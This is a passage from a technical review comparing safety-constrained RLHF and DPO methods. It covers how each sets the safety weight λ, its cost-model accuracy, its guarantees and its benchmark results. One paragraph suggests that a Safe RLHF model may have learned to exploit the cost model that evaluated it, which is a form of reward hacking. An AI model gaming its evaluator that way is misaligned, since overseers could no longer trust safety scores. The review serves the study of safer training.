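| The worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Higher costs, linear weights | 94% ± 3 | 34.2% | 28.9% |
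| Higher costs, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Higher costs, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Higher costs, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Two of the seven RAD versions had a lower average share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, although Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD as consistently better. The CVaR version had the highest share, even though it reduced the average cost by about 8% less than Safe RLHF did. A lower average cost therefore does not always mean fewer unsafe responses.

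The HarmBench results are less decisive because many comparisons were ties and the standard deviations across seeds were often as large as the gaps between wins and losses. The power and exponential weightings had the clearest advantages. RAD also uses no critic, while Safe RLHF uses PPO with critics, so the constraint was not the only difference between them.

### When a sampled average is too low

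Researchers can measure average cost only on a sample, so a model can appear to meet its limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a safety test on prompts held out from training. If m responses have an average cost C̄ and a standard deviation s, the model passes a limit b only if

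C̄ + ts/√m ≤ b.

The number t depends on the acceptable risk of approving a model that breaks its limit. For a 10% risk, t is about 1.28 with a large sample. If a model fails, the procedure returns no model. The guarantee assumes that the sample average is approximately normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

With 4,000 responses, the extra margin is small. The earlier model, with costs of −5 on nine responses out of ten and 20 on the other, has an average cost of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5. If a test sample matched those figures, ts/√m would be about 0.15 and the model would easily pass a limit of 0. The test protects against sampling error, but it can still approve a model that gives severely harmful responses 10% of the time.

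Training makes passing more likely by using a stricter constraint, which adds a larger multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. With the published settings and a batch of 128 responses, the multiple is about 0.5. The example model's adjusted cost is then −2.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 1.25, which breaks the limit. Most of the protection against occasional harmful responses therefore comes from the training constraint, which penalizes variation in cost.

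Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee with 30 trials on Qwen2-1.5B, using a limit of 0 and training sets of 1,000 examples. No trial returned a model that broke the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the trials were independent, this would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is barely enough to support the promised maximum of 10%. The trials used resampled training data, so they may not have been fully independent. Every model also passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

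A second experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B at five limits, with one trial for each.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Missed | Missed |
| High-confidence method | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This is the most direct evidence that Safe RLHF can miss its limit. The held-out dataset was large, so sampling error in the final measurement probably doesn't explain the result. Errors in how the cost model judges harm cannot explain it, because the model's own scores decided what passed. λ may not have settled, or the lower costs learned on training prompts may not have carried over fully to new ones. The table omits λ and the size of the misses, and a single trial is weak evidence of how often they happen.

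It is also unclear how much the high-confidence constraint itself contributed, because the method, like RAD, replaces PPO with a critic-free algorithm that scores each response against another response to the same prompt. A fairer baseline would use that algorithm with an ordinary limit set a few points lower. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the high-confidence model less harmful than Safe RLHF 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

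### When the cost model is wrong

Even a correctly measured average cost can misrepresent safety if the cost model is inaccurate. Dai and colleagues report two kinds of test accuracy for the cost model from each of the three rounds, and for one trained on data from all three.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
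| Classifies a response as harmful or harmless | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

In the later rounds, the cost model misclassified about one response in seven. Training can amplify the effect of these errors because it favours responses that the cost model scores low, including harmful ones it misclassifies as safe. The crowdworkers' figure of 2.45% is therefore stronger evidence of safety than a low violation rate measured by the cost model. RePO's violation rate of 3.9% on Alpaca-7B, for example, is below the first-round cost model's error rate of 4.4%.

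In the RePO experiments on Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, but GPT-4o rated SACPO safer. The model trained with Safe RLHF may have learned to exploit the cost model that later evaluated it. However, GPT-4o mostly rated responses to prompts from other datasets, so the methods may also have generalized differently. On Llama3.2-3B, both judges rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO.

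A cost limit can be meaningless if the cost model is trained on too little preference data. When Ji and colleagues trained a cost model for images and text on 5,000 safety preferences, it ranked only 54.5% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance, and classified 66.1% of responses correctly. With 30,000 preferences, these figures rose to 80.4% and 89.7%. The reward model needed much less data, reaching 82.2% accuracy with 5,000 preferences.

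The high-confidence method trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses, without labels marking each one as harmful or harmless. This leaves the zero point of its scores arbitrary, as with reward models. The 10% guarantee holds for those scores, but it doesn't ensure that people would judge the average response harmless.

RAD avoids part of this problem because its constraint measures the change from a reference model, so a constant added to every cost cancels out. Its reported shares of safe responses still depend on the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues describe a cost model trained with the standard comparison loss, but also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds safety labels. If they used those labels, the shares are easier to interpret.

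### Value errors and missed limits

To link a missed limit to lag bias, a researcher would need the critic's value errors recorded alongside λ, as well as the final average cost. The published results for these methods do not include all three. The curves for RePO, for example, show only average cost and the number of unsafe responses.

Lag bias also cannot explain these methods' results, because none of them uses a mixed critic, one that predicts reward and cost together. Safe RLHF, its two extensions and RePO predict reward and cost separately, while RAD and the high-confidence method have no critic. Safe RLHF must therefore have missed the limits of −9 and −12 for some reason other than a mixed critic falling behind λ. Errors in the separate critics could still have slowed or distorted the policy updates, but only a record of those errors could show whether they did.

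## Results from methods that fix, precompute or stabilize the safety weight

If changes in λ seriously harmed training, methods that fix or stabilize it should meet their safety limits more reliably without losing helpfulness. Published comparisons test this only indirectly, because most also change the loss, the training data or the cost model. The adaptive baseline is also usually Safe RLHF, which predicts reward and cost separately, so when a fixed weight beats it, the cause must be something other than a critic that lags behind changes in λ.

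### Seven fixed weights and one adaptive run

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model with the original. Weights of 0.5 and below favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, while weights of 5 and above favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adaptive run improved on both.

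This is evidence against serious damage from a moving λ, at least with separate critics, and weaker evidence that moving λ helps. In theory a fixed weight can do just as well, because the policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes the Lagrangian at the final λ. If the adaptive run beat every fixed weight, the seven values may have missed the right one, training may have stopped before the policies settled, or a gradually changing λ may have made the problem easier to learn. The difference could also be due to chance, since the comparison does not measure variation between runs.

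The tested values of ν are widely spaced in the range that matters. Cost has half the total weight at ν = 1, two thirds at ν = 2, and five sixths at ν = 5. An untested value such as 1.5 or 3 might have matched the adaptive run.

The relative strength of the KL penalty may also have differed. Safe RLHF keeps it constant relative to the combined reward and cost. If the fixed-weight runs added the penalty to R − νC with the usual coefficient of 0.1 and no rescaling, its relative strength would have been 0.1/(1 + ν), or about 0.001 at ν = 100. The model trained at ν = 100 would then have been much freer to drift from the reference model, which could explain some of its poor performance.

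A closer test would fix ν at the value where the adaptive λ settled, match the KL penalty, repeat both runs with several seeds, and report average costs.

### A fixed penalty that applies only above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep λ fixed and penalize only an average cost above the limit. Training maximizes

E[R] − λ max(J, 0),

where J is the excess of the average cost over the limit, as before.

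The two answers from earlier show how this differs from an ordinary fixed weight. The full answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1, and the cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With a limit of 0, the best policy gives the full answer two thirds of the time. Giving it more often raises reward and cost by equal amounts, so the penalty exceeds the added reward for any λ above 1. Giving it less often lowers the reward without reducing the penalty, which is already zero. The optimum is therefore the same for λ = 2, 20 or 200. With an ordinary weight of 20, the best policy would give only the cautious answer.

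The general condition is that λ must exceed the rate at which reward is lost per unit of cost avoided at the limit. If the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit, each further unit of violation adds no more reward than that, so the penalty from a λ above that rate always outweighs the gain.

The optimal Lagrange multiplier isn't known in advance, so Pandit and colleagues prove a cruder result that does not need it. If rewards are at most R_max in size, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps the optimal policy's average cost no more than ε above the limit. Their proof compares a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε, whose penalized score would be below zero, with a safe policy, whose score is assumed to be at least zero. That assumption holds only if rewards cannot be negative. If they can fall to −R_max, the same argument needs a weight of 2R_max/ε.

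The experiments use λ = 20 and a cost model whose scores run from 0 to 1. For rewards between −10 and 10, the corrected bound allows the average cost to exceed its limit by 1, the full range of the cost model, so it guarantees nothing. The penalty may still work if 20 is above the multiplier needed to enforce the limit. The theorem also applies to the best possible policy rather than the one training reaches, and it bounds only the average cost.

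The weight isn't entirely fixed in practice, because the published update includes the cost term only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. The effective weight therefore switches between 0 and 20. If a constant weight of 2 would keep average cost at the limit, plain gradient steps would hold the policy near the limit by applying the penalty in about a tenth of batches. Pandit and colleagues compute separate advantages for reward and cost, which avoids the great difficulty that a single critic trained on the combined signal would have in following those jumps.

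The sign of the cost limit is worth checking before reproducing the method, because the settings list the limit as −0.4 and −0.5 even though costs are never negative. If the code subtracts this number from the cost, as the published equation does, the penalty never switches off. It seems more likely that the code adds the number, as Safe RLHF's equations do, which makes the limits 0.4 and 0.5.

### Separating the penalty from the cost model

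Pandit and colleagues replaced both the cost model and the penalty, and they also trained models with only one of the two changes. People judged the responses to the researchers' own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, also judged the JailbreakBench responses.

| | Original cost model, adaptive λ | Original cost model, fixed penalty | New cost model, adaptive λ | New cost model, fixed penalty |
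|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own prompts: safe | 64.0% | 70.3% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| Own prompts: safe and helpful | 59.2% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 90.3% |
| JailbreakBench: safe | 57.0% | 67.5% | 71.0% | 91.5% |
| JailbreakBench: safe and helpful | 47.0% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 85.5% |
| JailbreakBench: safe according to WildGuard | 53.0% | 63.5% | 68.0% | 93.5% |

With the cost model held constant, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 to 21 percentage points in the human evaluations. In three of the four comparisons, a larger share of the safe responses were also helpful, so the models did not become safer by becoming unhelpful. These are the strongest published results in favour of fixing the weight.

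These results still don't show that a moving λ caused the difference. The fixed-penalty method also drops the division by 1 + λ and puts the whole KL penalty in the reward stream. Its fixed weight of 20 may simply have been stricter than the adaptive λ, which stayed in single digits in the published curve for Safe RLHF's first round. The table also doesn't include the spread between training runs.

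Another possible explanation for the worse results with adaptive λ and the new cost model is that λ moved too slowly. Because the new costs run only from 0 to 1, λ must be larger to have the same effect, but the excess that drives it upward is smaller. Under Safe RLHF's rule with α = 0.01, λ would need about 950 updates to rise from 1 to 20 if the excess stayed at 0.1. This explanation assumes that the runs used that learning rate.

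A separate test compared a safety weight λ that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. With the varying weight, nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts fell below the cost threshold. With the fixed weight, all of them did, but many had low rewards. Because the fixed weight was at least three times as large, the test shows the effect of a stronger penalty and provides little evidence about the effect of changing the weight during training.

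Changing only the cost model also made a large difference, though evidence on which kind is better is mixed. Pandit and colleagues train their cost model as a classifier, using only labels that mark responses as safe or harmful. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than their cost model trained on both labels and comparisons.

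Pandit and colleagues argue that this combination is flawed because comparisons outnumber labels as the number of responses grows, which can push a safe response's cost above zero. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with labels for both responses, so the number of label terms grows in step with the number of comparison terms. When the terms are counted this way, the safe response in Pandit and colleagues' example gets a cost of −0.45 instead of 0.1.

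Their empirical evidence is stronger. Both cost models were trained on the same Safe RLHF data and tested on the same 1,000 examples. The original design labelled 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, while the new one mislabelled 22. The original's overall accuracy was 57.8%, far below the roughly 86% that Dai and colleagues report for their later cost models, so a difference in thresholds or training may account for some of the gap.

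### Solving for the weight before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate λ first and then train the model once with that value. Substituting the best policy for a fixed λ, given earlier, into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β E[ln E₀ exp((R − λ(C − b))/β)],

where b is the cost limit, the outer average is over prompts, and E₀ is an average over the reference model's responses. The right λ minimizes D, and the slope of D is the limit minus the average cost of the best policy for that λ.

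Developers can estimate D without training anything. Huang and colleagues illustrated the calculation using 1,000 prompts and 128 Alpaca-7B responses to each, which they scored with Safe RLHF's first-round cost model. D is convex, so it has no false minima, and gradient descent on λ converged quickly. Developers can reuse the scores to find λ for a different limit or KL strength. The limit, like RAD's, is a required improvement over the reference model.

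A fixed λ rules out lag bias, but it has to be accurate, because a weak KL penalty makes the policy very sensitive to λ. For example, if the reference model gives the full and cautious answers equally often, β is 0.1 and the cost limit is 0, the right value is λ = 0.977, which gives the full answer a probability of 67%. At λ = 0.9 that probability rises to 95% and the average cost becomes 0.86, while at λ = 1.05 it falls to 18% and the average cost becomes −1.45. Over many prompts the change would be more gradual, because the policy would switch between answers at different values of λ for different prompts.

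Estimating D from samples is also difficult when β is small. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 500 million times the weight, so the estimate for each prompt may depend almost entirely on the highest-scoring sample. A fine-tuned model can learn to write responses that don't appear in 128 samples from the reference model.

Li and colleagues object that a neural network may not reach the ideal policy that the calculation assumes. If it doesn't, its average cost can miss the limit even when the calculated λ is correct. An adaptive λ responds to the cost of the actual policy, so it can correct for this. Huang and colleagues report that their calculation predicted the safety improvement of trained models well, which suggests that the error was manageable in their experiments.

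### Training on preference pairs without a critic

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, measured against the reference model. DPO has no critic, so λ can't cause lag bias in DPO-based methods, even if λ changes during training.

The formula for the best policy shows why SACPO, one of the baselines for RePO, can train for helpfulness first and for safety second:

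π₀ exp((R − λC)/β) = [π₀ exp(R/β)] × exp(−C/(β/λ)).

The first stage produces the policy in square brackets, apart from a rescaling. The second uses that policy as its reference model and lowers the cost with a KL strength of β/λ, which is 0.05 when β = 0.1 and λ = 2. λ therefore controls how far the second stage can move from the first stage's policy. Li and colleagues describe SACPO as trying several fixed values of λ, while Huang and colleagues object that its conservative choice may not solve the original constrained problem.

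SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, has no multiplier. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, the method swaps the labels of any pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then trains with DPO. It also adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the optimization problem. SafeDPO has no cost limit to set, so developers can only check afterwards whether the model meets one.

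Two other methods still adjust λ during training. Constrained DPO reweights or rebuilds the preference data according to the current λ. Primal-dual DPO (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) optimizes on separate reward and cost preferences, combined through a Lagrangian. Li and colleagues point out that neither method has a guarantee for the last iterate.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that Constrained DPO achieved significantly higher rewards than an earlier safe RLHF method under the same safety constraint. Both methods adjust λ, so freezing it cannot explain the improvement. The improvement might come from the absence of a critic, but it might also come from the different loss or the use of existing preference pairs instead of fresh responses.

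| Method | Does the safety weight change during training? | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Fixed coefficient, but the penalty switches on and off | Separate predictions for reward and cost |
| One-shot dualization | No, calculated beforehand | Any critic has a fixed target |
| SACPO | No | None |
| SafeDPO | It has no multiplier | None |
| Constrained DPO | Yes | None |
| Primal-dual DPO | Yes | None |

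Human judges also compared Certifiable Safe RLHF with other methods on 1,172 prompts. They found it less harmful than Safe RLHF 677 times and more harmful 455 times. Against SACPO, which also uses a fixed weight, the counts were 554 and 509, so the judges rated the two methods similarly safe. But the prompts came from the same collection as the training data for Certifiable Safe RLHF's cost model, which may have given it an advantage over both.

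### Predicting the next update

The optimistic primal-dual method of Li and colleagues lets λ change but is designed to prevent the circling seen in the earlier two-variable example. It keeps a predicted and an actual version of both the policy and λ. At each step, it predicts the next policy and the next λ, then updates the actual policy using the predicted λ and the actual λ using the predicted policy. Each update therefore accounts for the change expected in the other variable.

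In their language model experiment, Li and colleagues apply the correction only to the multiplier. If gₜ is the usual direction for ln λ at step t, they use

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

Suppose the excess cost g falls from 3 to 1 in one step. Ignoring the extra factor of λ in the log-scale rule, the corrected value is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so λ starts to fall while the policy is still over the limit, which reduces overshoot. Over a run, the corrected values add up to the ordinary updates plus one extra copy of the latest g, apart from a starting term, so the method acts much like the proportional term in PID control.

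For policies that can take any probability distribution, Li and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges to the exact solution. A combined measure of the distance in policy and λ is bounded by a quantity that shrinks by a constant factor ρ, below 1, at every step. For neural policies the bound has an additional term,

2(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) × gap,

where the gap grows with the error in each policy update. If ρ is 0.99, the multiple approaches 200, so small errors in every update could leave a large final error.

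Li and colleagues attribute the update errors to sampling and numerical approximation, and say that large batches can make them arbitrarily small. Averaging over more responses would not remove a lagging mixed critic's error, because that error is systematic. The theorem therefore allows for lag bias as part of the gap but gives no reason to expect that bias to shrink.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's first-round reward and cost models. Li and colleagues chose high learning rates to make the standard method unstable. Compared with Safe RLHF's rates, their policy rate was about five times as high, their critic rate was ten times as high, and their multiplier rate of 0.5 was 12.5 to 50 times as high. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended training with worse safety. The optimistic version also scored better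 on both reward and safety on evaluation prompts.

Only the multiplier's update differed between runs, so this is cleaner evidence than most that the path of λ can affect the final model. It shows that the correction makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it does not show that Safe RLHF is unstable at its published settings. The same reward and cost models were used for training and evaluation. Li and colleagues report a single critic learning rate, which is consistent with either critic design, so the result cannot distinguish lag bias from ordinary overshoot.

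### Applying the weight when the model generates text

LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues described earlier, finds λ by binary search and then uses it to choose among an unchanged model's responses. They set λ using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses to each. Because LARA has no critic and its policy doesn't change, it is a good way to see what a well-chosen fixed weight can achieve. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B when choosing among 20 responses.

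| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.066 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.605 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.373 | −4.52 |
| −5 | No solution | – |

LARA met every limit that the model could meet. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.5 multiplied λ by more than ten, because few of the 20 responses were any safer. An adaptive multiplier in fine-tuning would behave similarly when the limit is close to the safest its policy can achieve. A very large λ can therefore indicate an unrealistic limit rather than unstable training.

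Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimate of λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but their bound is extremely loose. If rewards, costs and the largest λ considered were all at most 1 in size and β were 0.1, the bound would include a factor of e⁸⁰, or about 5 × 10³⁴. The measured costs in the table are much better evidence that the calibration works.

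They then compared LARA with Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, using the same base model, preference data and judges. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness according to both the Safe RLHF project's scoring models and GPT-4o-mini. The scoring models rated LARA more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equally. So Safe RLHF, whose λ moves during training, did better than LARA, which freezes λ, and SafeDPO, which has no λ. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because Safe RLHF can teach the model new responses, while LARA can only choose among those the model already writes.

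Pandit and colleagues select responses in a similar way but apply their penalty to each response separately. If at least one candidate is safe and λ is large enough, the chosen response can exceed the limit only slightly. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average. They tested the method on 80 prompts with 10 candidates each. A person judged 76 of the selected responses safe when the candidates came from the researchers' own fine-tuned model, and 49 when they came from Safe RLHF. This comparison also reflects how each model was trained.

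LARA's results also reveal a problem with using a language model as the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when λ went from 0 to 0.6 or 2, although the scoring models' harm scores changed clearly. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. It seems to have rated overall quality both times, which would hide much of the trade-off that λ controls. Dai and colleagues' comparison of seven fixed weights may also have been less sensitive to ν than average rewards and costs would have been, because GPT-4 was the judge, although it compared pairs of responses instead of rating each one.
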